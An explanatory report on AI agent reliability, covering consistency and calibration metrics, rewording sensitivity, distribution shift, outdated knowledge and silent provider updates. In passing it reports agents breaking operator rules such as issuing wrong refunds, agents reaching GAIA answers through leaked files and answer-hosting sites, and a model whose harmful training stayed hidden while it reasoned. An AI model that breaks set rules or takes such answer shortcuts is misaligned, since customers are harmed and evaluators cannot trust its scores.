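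The Brier score also rises with accuracy, so the two measures are less separate than they look. On a customer-service benchmark, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a predictability of 0.844. An agent with the same accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence after every task would have scored 0.837. The older GPT-5.2 did worse than this kind of constant guess. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a predictability of 0.695, while stating 60.3% every time would have scored 0.761.

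**Safety** has a narrow meaning in this framework. The tester sets rules for the agent, such as checking a customer's identity, and records two numbers. Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks in which it broke no rule. The harm score, S_harm, is 1 minus the average severity in the tasks where it did break one, with the worst violation in each task counting as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The combined score is

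R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.4, so its safety was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averages hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment. But the safety score is itself a kind of average, so an agent that does the worst kind of damage in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. A hospital or a bank would also want to see the list of violations.

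### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, dealing with a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

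Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the testers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero. Runs still differed, partly because of small numerical effects on the providers' servers. The testers also had another model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They caused timeouts, server errors and similar faults in a fifth of tool calls, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

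The main result is that accuracy rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Comparing slopes exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because even weak agents score high on reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80%, but their reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails nearly everything in the same way each time still gets most of the points for consistency and robustness. A fairer comparison is how much each new model reduces the remaining shortfall from a perfect score. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the shortfall in accuracy on τ-bench halved and the shortfall in reliability fell by about 40%, so reliability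 still lags, but only modestly.

The dimensions changed at different rates. The table shows scores on the cleaned τ-bench. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Rewording | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
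| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Outcome consistency improved least between the two OpenAI models, rising by 0.03 while accuracy rose by 19 points. Even that rise is uncertain because, with 26 tasks, two tasks going from four successes to five would more than account for it. Google's models improved more. Claude 3 Haiku mostly fails but is more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues found more generally that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

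Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA, the mix of actions scored 0.81 for consistency and the order scored 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in planning. Some of the gap follows from the definitions, because two runs can match in mix without matching in order, but not the reverse.

Calibration improved clearly, most of all in Claude models, but discrimination did not keep up. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse, so the newer models' confidence ratings matched their overall success rates more closely but were not much better at showing which tasks they would fail. In an extreme case, the calibration of Google's small Flash model on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between versions 2.5 and 3.5, while its discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance. The old version's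 ratings would have been more useful to a company that planned to have staff check only the low-confidence answers, although the new version gets far more answers right.

Most agents scored close to the maximum on robustness to faulty tools and changed formats. The result for faulty tools is weak evidence of robustness because, in the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after these retries, so agents would have had to deal with errors in roughly 2% of all calls.

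Safety also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, though GPT-5.5's violations on τ-bench had an average severity of 0.6, slightly above the value for a medium violation.

### Sensitivity to rewording

An agent that depends on a benchmark's particular wording will fail some users, because they don't know that wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed more in robustness to rewording than in any other kind of robustness. On τ-bench, most of the leading models performed nearly as well when the wording changed, but several did much worse on GAIA. The likely reason is that τ-bench's airline desk allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas in GAIA's open web searches it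 can send the agent in a different direction from the start.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) studied rewording on its own. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them, for example by adding a polite request, giving the reader a profession or breaking the question into smaller ones. A second model removed any version whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight models with freely downloadable weights then answered all the remaining versions.

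One problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. Phi-4, one of the eight models, gave the correct 188 mm for the original and for versions written for an artist or in very polite language. When another version asked for each book's thickness in turn before the total, Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems with their original wording. It solved 38.2% in every version of the wording and 99.2% in at least one. The gap between these last two figures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

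The lower figure counts a problem as solved only if the model answers all of its roughly 20 wordings correctly, just as pass^k requires success on every run. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of 21 wordings would get all of them right only 34% of the time. Phi-4's 38.2% is therefore compatible with high accuracy on any one wording, and the gap does not predict how the model will do with an ordinary user.

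Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain from rewording, and that the difference grows almost linearly with accuracy. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that already gets 93.4% right can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4.

Rewording changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The ratio used by Rabanser and colleagues misses these changes when they cancel out. If new wording breaks five tasks and fixes five others, accuracy stays the same and the agent scores a perfect 1. GPT-5.5's score of 1.00 on τ-bench might hide such changes. Someone choosing an agent should check how many individual tasks changed result, as well as whether the total did.

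Some of the measured effect may come from the method. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their automatic checks with human judgement. When they used other models to write, check and mark the problems, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, although the ranking of the eight tested models hardly changed. The tested models were also small, so the results may not carry over to the leading ones.

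### Objections and limits

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. One is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state complete confidence every time. But they reply that models are still far from that point on realistic tasks, that researchers keep making harder benchmarks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

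This objection is stronger for some metrics than for others. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64 on outcome consistency, and one with 99% cannot score below 0.96, so at high accuracy that metric adds little information. Safety metrics still add information, because failures on the remaining 1% of tasks could be as minor as a misnamed folder or as serious as a deleted database. How accurate an agent needs to be also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code these tools write. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks can be a useful assistant, but it is not reliable enough to run a customer-service desk alone.

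The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks five times for birthday party ideas probably hopes for five different lists, and an agent that can try another approach may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any metric. This is sensible, but it makes the single overall score less meaningful, because two buyers with different needs would rank the same agents differently.

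Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and one harness for each, so another harness might change the results. GPT-4o, which judged safety, makes mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation, so agents that work best at a higher setting may be less consistent than these scores suggest. The five runs also don't test whether an agent will behave the same way in six months, so they recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

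Errors in a benchmark can look like faults in the agent. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident. On the original τ-bench tasks, the Princeton group measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 52.8% and its calibration at 0.56. On the cleaned set, these rose to 71.8% and 0.77. Benchmark flaws can also raise scores. On GAIA, the group found the correct answer in a file the agent could open, and many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The group has since closed these routes, but earlier results may be too high.

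### How many trials a low failure rate needs

The tests described so far can reveal frequent failures, but showing that failures are rare takes far more runs. A simple calculation gives how many are needed.

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is q and its runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

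(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a model completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, q, satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For a small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails.

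By this calculation, an agent that completed all 26 tasks of the cleaned τ-bench would have shown only that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 11%. Repeating each task five times gives 130 runs but doesn't lower the bound to 3/130, because five attempts at one task are not independent samples of what customers ask. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks would give a bound of just under 2%.

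A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. The result also depends on how many failures the judge catches. If the judge misses half of them, a clean record over 30,000 runs supports a failure rate of only 1 in 5,000 or lower.

Testing alone cannot show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. The aviation and nuclear industries also analyse how each part could fail and how likely that is, which is much harder for a model whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

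The rule also holds only if the 30,000 runs resemble the agent's real work and the agent stays the same throughout. A clean record on simple bookings is weak evidence that the agent will handle disputed refunds reliably. If the provider replaces the model after 20,000 runs, the tester has to restart the count from zero unless they can show that the change did not affect performance on the task.

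## How a fixed model falls behind a changing world

A model with unchanged weights can still make more mistakes every year. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output, and L the cost of answering f(x) when y is correct. The model's expected error is

E = Σ P(x, y) L(f(x), y),

which adds up the cost of every possible case, weighted by how often the case occurs. If f and L stay fixed, E can change only because P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, has changed. Not every such shift does harm. If easy cases become more common, the error falls.

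### Three kinds of shift

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the chance that each output is correct for a given input. P(y) is how common each correct output is, and P(x|y) is the chance of each input given that output. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, uses these factors to define three kinds of shift. All three can affect a bank's fraud model, which takes the details of a card payment as input and outputs whether the payment is fraudulent.

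In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose more customers start shopping abroad, but any given payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The model may still do worse, because it learned from few foreign payments and its estimates for them are rough.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, thieves might obtain a batch of card numbers and double the amount of fraud, while fraudulent payments look the same as before.

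In concept drift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose small grocery payments are innocent until thieves start using them to test stolen cards. A fixed fraud model keeps giving these payments a low risk score. Concept drift is especially hard to notice because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, the inputs can have the same distribution before and after. The bank finds out only when customers dispute the payments, perhaps weeks later.

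These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. When fraud doubles, almost every payment becomes more likely to be fraudulent, so label shift also changes P(y|x). The direction of causation can suggest which distribution will stay fixed. A disease causes its symptoms, so P(x|y) may well stay the same as the disease becomes rarer. A borrower's income affects whether they repay, so in that case P(y|x) is more likely to stay fixed. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, so two reports of concept drift may describe different problems.

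### When a condition becomes rarer

Label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, can make a test's positive results much less reliable even if the test itself hasn't changed. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and 90% of people without it (its specificity). If prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, falls from 20% to 5%, the share of positive results that are correct falls from about 69% to about 32%.

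| Per 1,000 people tested | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correct positives | 180 | 45 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 69% | 32% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, the share in the last row is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

A doctor who had learned to take the alarms seriously would now be wrong about two times in three. The test's overall accuracy is still 90%, and its AUROC would not change either, because AUROC measures how well the test separates sick people from healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The share of negative results that are correct has risen slightly, from 97.3% to 99.4%.

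This kind of shift is easy to correct without changing the model's weights if the new prevalence is known. The odds that a person has the disease before testing have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.053, so the odds after a positive result shrink by the same factor, from 2.25 to about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. But the correction assumes that the features of each class have not changed, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) explains. If the remaining patients also have milder symptoms, sensitivity will fall too, and the corrected figure will be wrong.

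### Sudden, gradual, seasonal and recurring change

Some shifts happen on a known date. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, which abruptly changed the inputs to models that used them. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models of suicide risk on patients from 2020. One method's AUROC was 0.850 when its training data ended in 2016 and 0.833 when they ended in 2015. The COVID-19 pandemic was another sudden shift, and it may have altered the causes of suicide risk as well as the records.

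Gradual change can do more damage in the end. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a model that predicts which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, will attract the most engagement. After 52 weeks without retraining, its AUROC had fallen from about 0.76 to below 0.45, slightly worse than random ranking.

Seasonal changes follow the calendar. A model trained on three months of winter weather will do badly in July and recover by January, which can look like a repair. Other changes recur at irregular intervals. A lender's model built during an economic boom may misjudge borrowers in a recession and become useful again afterwards. In both cases, old data can become relevant again, so age alone is a poor reason to discard them.

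### Models that change their own data

A model's decisions can also cause the shift. If a lender's model rejects everyone from a certain district, the lender never sees whether they would have repaid, so retraining won't correct a mistaken prediction about them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision affects the result itself. Suppose a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, which prevents the sepsis. The alert is then recorded as a false alarm, so the model's measured performance gets worse even though the alert helped, and a retrained version may learn to stop flagging such patients.

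The theory of performative prediction deals with models whose use changes what they predict. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)],

the average loss ℓ over the cases z that the model itself brings about. Ordinary retraining minimises the loss on the data from the previous version, and releasing the new version then changes the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting cycle of shift and retraining.

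Whether the cycle settles depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a journey of m minutes on a road, but the actual journey takes 50 − m minutes because drivers avoid roads with long forecasts. If the app forecasts 20 minutes, more drivers take the road and the journey takes 30. The retrained app forecasts 30, drivers stay away, and the journey takes 20, so the forecasts alternate between 20 and 30 indefinitely. If drivers respond half as strongly, so that the journey takes 37.5 − m/2 minutes, successive forecasts are 20, 27.5, 23.75 and about 25.6. They approach 25, where the forecast matches the actual journey time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies this kind of equilibrium, where further retraining changes nothing, and finds the same loop in language-model systems that help generate and select their own training data. An equilibrium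 can still be bad, as it is when the lender refuses the whole district.

### How common and how fast decline is

The often quoted figure that 91% of AI models get worse with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). Vela and colleagues applied four standard methods of predicting a number (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network) to 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date, and divided its squared error by the error at training time. They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and dataset.

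The 91% figure is a share of experimental combinations, not a fall in accuracy or the proportion of AI products that deteriorate in use. Vela and colleagues do not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation, and they tested no language models.

Their more durable finding is that whether a model degrades depends heavily on the method used to build it. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate. A fixed model's expected error cannot rise unless the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes, so their conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data goes too far. But the same shift may ruin one model and leave another unharmed, and a chart of the quantity being predicted can look stable while its relation to the inputs changes.

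Later work gives a better idea of how far a fixed model falls behind. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a language model trained once, on news from January 2012, with one they updated every month. On later news, the first model's perplexity was 30% higher than the second's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Some of the gap may come from the updated model's extra training rather than its newer data.

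Xiong and colleagues measured ageing over a much longer period, using records from Mass General Brigham and checking the results at Duke University's hospitals. Their models predicted whether a patient with a mental-health diagnosis would attempt suicide within a year. For a model of age Δ, they averaged

(AUROC of a new model − AUROC of the old one) / (AUROC of the new model − 0.5)

over the available years, with both models tested on the same patients. The result is the share of the new model's advantage over chance that the old one has lost. A regression on all the data available at the time lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If a new model had an AUROC of 0.80, the eight-year-old one would have about 0.76. Models built on a single year's data aged much faster, losing more than 17% in eight years.

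A loss of that size is serious for a hospital, though not a collapse, and it is far slower than the forum model's decline. Models also don't always decline over short periods. Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study, for example, found no detectable drift over six months. No single rate of ageing fits all these cases.

### Building a model to last

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, asked whether some model designs stay accurate for longer than others. One test used 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, which the models had to label as male or female. They trained each model on all portraits up to a given year and tested it on portraits from later years. A forgetting curve plots the model's accuracy against the number of years since that cutoff.

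Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns wherever they occur in an image, were the most accurate at first but lost accuracy fastest. The two best averaged about 93% accuracy on portraits from the last period they had trained on and 79% on later ones, a loss of nearly 14 points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, lost only 7.1 points, from 69.3% to about 62%. At the widest time gaps between training and test portraits, all the models had similar accuracy, close to that of guessing.

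Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to lose their predictive value, as hairstyles and clothes change. The portrait results support this less clearly than the drops in percentage points suggest, because guessing scores 50% and the perceptron started only 19 points above that. It lost 37% of its advantage over chance, while the convolutional networks lost about 32% of theirs. The networks also remained far more accurate on later portraits, so most buyers would still be right to choose them.

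Holzinger and Colletti also tested large image models whose weights they left frozen, training only a final layer. These models appeared steadier, losing 7.9 to 10.4 points, but other researchers had already trained them on modern image collections. A version whose portraits stopped in 1950 had therefore, in effect, been trained on later fashions. Prior exposure to later data may also explain why most models lost just 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUROC when sorting scientific papers by subject, since all of them relied on a language model that had already learned the vocabulary of later years.

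Madaan and colleagues tried to prepare models for the future using only the past. They worked on six tasks, from news summaries to satellite images, with models of 70 million to 770 million weights. One approach averaged the weights of earlier versions. Another extended the recent trend:

next weights = current weights + α (current weights − previous weights).

Neither method reliably beat using the latest model. When the researchers chose α using future data, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so moving the weights backwards would have worked better. Shrinking all the latest weights slightly helped on the two news-text tasks but gave poor results on the other four. These models are small by current standards, but the difficulty does not depend on size, because past data cannot determine which adjustment will help without an assumption about how the world will change.

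Xiong and colleagues make such an assumption in their method, ADAPT, which treats plausible futures as mixtures of past and present patterns. It fits a model to each period, keeps the mixtures that still work on current patients, and chooses the model whose worst result across those mixtures is best. ADAPT lost 2.6% of its advantage over chance after two years and 7.7% after eight, compared with 5.1% and 12.1% for the ordinary regression. It was also slightly more accurate when new. At Duke its two-year loss was again 2.6%. The improvement may not hold in a pandemic unlike anything in the records, because the mixtures would not cover it. An owner using ADAPT still has to watch for drift and eventually retrain.

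A low rate of ageing is also easy to achieve with a model that is less accurate from the start. A more cautious method in the same study lost only 5.2% in eight years, but it had the lowest starting accuracy of all.

### New users compared with new dates

A chatbot's inputs shift whenever its users change what they ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with an archive of real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained 81 models on various slices of the archive and tested them in 192 situations where the new prompts came from a later period, a different group of users or a different region. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a reference model trained on prompts from the same slice as the test prompts.

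The models lost 73% of these contests on average. Seegmiller and Preum call this a large performance drop in their summary, but a model can lose most contests with answers that are only slightly worse. The models lost far less often when only time differed. In that case, the older models lost 44% of contests and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. Across user groups, the models lost 87% and won 2%, and across regions they lost 88% and won 1%.

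Within a single year, a change of users mattered much more than the passage of time. The size of the measured shift doesn't explain this, because prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months. One possible reason is that heavy users often send near-copies of the same prompt, so the reference model may have been trained on requests almost identical to those in its test. That would exaggerate its lead. Still, a company that opens its chatbot to a new group of customers should not assume that last month's test results apply to them.

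### Ageing knowledge in language models

A language model also stores facts, some of which go out of date. Its training cutoff is the latest date its training data cover. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released that June, and *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. The second model will stay available until at least September 2027, when its newest facts will be more than a year old.

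*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as having drifted for a model if the correct answer now differs from the correct answer at the model's cutoff. The researchers asked six models 3,511 questions about who held positions such as prime minister, football coach or company chair. One of them, Llama 2, has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left at the end of 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff. A cutoff marks only the newest material a model has seen, so its answers can reflect older information.

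Elbadry and colleagues distinguish these stale answers from invented ones. Llama 2 gave an invented answer when it named Slaven Bilić as coach of the Croatian club Lokomotiva, since he appears nowhere in the club's recorded list of coaches. A user can't tell the two kinds of error apart by how confident the model seems. Existing detectors based on uncertainty or signs of falsehood identified outdated facts with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. A detector trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.83 to 0.95, but users of a commercial chatbot don't have access to that activity.

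Adding a date to the question does not reliably fix the problem either. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models about earlier versions of medical guidelines, naming the year. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current versions. That would matter to a lawyer checking whether a doctor had followed the guidelines of the time.

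### What web search repairs

Web search can supply facts from after the cutoff if the system searches, finds a current source and uses it. Any of these steps can fail. Some systems search only when the model seems uncertain, but models often give outdated facts with full confidence. In mid-2025, broadcasters from 18 countries tested four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). RNZ (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. All three could search the web by then.

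A model that finds an old page through search can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had been reversed. They first checked that a model answered correctly without help, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. In the main comparison, the document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a stress test, the much stronger GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Giving a model only one document is a harsh test, since a real search usually returns several pages and some may be current. When the document was up to date, the models followed it 97% to 100% of the time, so they used documents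 without reliably checking whether they still applied.

Dates on the documents helped surprisingly little. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same guidance twice, dating the question once before the guidance was withdrawn and once after, and the answers changed only modestly. Once they explicitly stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Few web pages carry such a notice. The researchers also reordered the search results by a mix of relevance, date and signs that newer guidance had replaced a document. This cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points where the dates were accurate.

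## How updates and serving faults change a model's behaviour

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The name covers several layers of software and hardware, and a change in any of them can alter the answers.

| Layer | Example of a change | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Behaviour shifts, even on tasks the training did not target |
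| Numerical precision | The provider stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory | Rounding tips close choices between words, and coarse rounding can lower quality |
| Hardware and compiler | The model moves to another type of chip | Calculations round differently, or a compiler fault corrupts the choice of words |
| Request routing | Traffic software sends a request to another group of servers | Some users get a differently configured system |
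| System prompt | The provider adds an instruction to be brief | Every conversation changes, including those that needed long answers |
| Default reasoning effort | The model reasons for less time before answering | Answers arrive sooner but are worse on hard tasks |
| Context handling | The harness removes old parts of a conversation | The model repeats work or forgets why it did something |

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies to unrelated questions about self-interest and dangerous requests looked normal even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse replies as the share of harmful advice rose. A provider could therefore damage a model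 in one update and not see the effect until a later update switched reasoning off.

Users can rarely tell which configuration they have. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their models through an API, which lets other software call a model. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two listed which snapshot each general name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the companies also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using.

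Choosing a dated snapshot should fix the weights, but other parts of the serving system can still change. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit number format, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them.

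### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. The same request to the same weights often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answer should never vary.

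The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

The exact total is 1,008. In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours are added together first, and their sum of 8 is large enough to change the rounded total. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of those additions slightly changes the probabilities.

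But rounding explains the variation only if the order of addition changes between requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip (GPU) adds results from its many parallel cores in whatever order they finish. The company says that generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

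Thinking Machines Lab instead traces the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. When a batch is large, each core can add up the numbers for one request alone. When a batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests at the same time, so the answer seems to vary at random.

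The company gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

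The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the routines that do the adding, so that they use the same order for every batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. They are slower, because the fixed order leaves some cores idle when few requests arrive. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after the group built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models. Even with these kernels, a different chip or software version can produce a different answer.

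Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding affects test scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Rounding could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models on a short test, but it is unlikely to make a good model score badly on a long one.

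Rounding differences affect reasoning models more because these models write long answers and their two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Using 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation in accuracy. Rounding doesn't favour wrong answers over right ones, so it should mainly make a model less consistent, with little effect on its average accuracy.

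### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Between August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic described them in a technical report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which InfoQ (2025) summarised. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

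From 25 August, a faulty setting on the TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and syntax errors turned up in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

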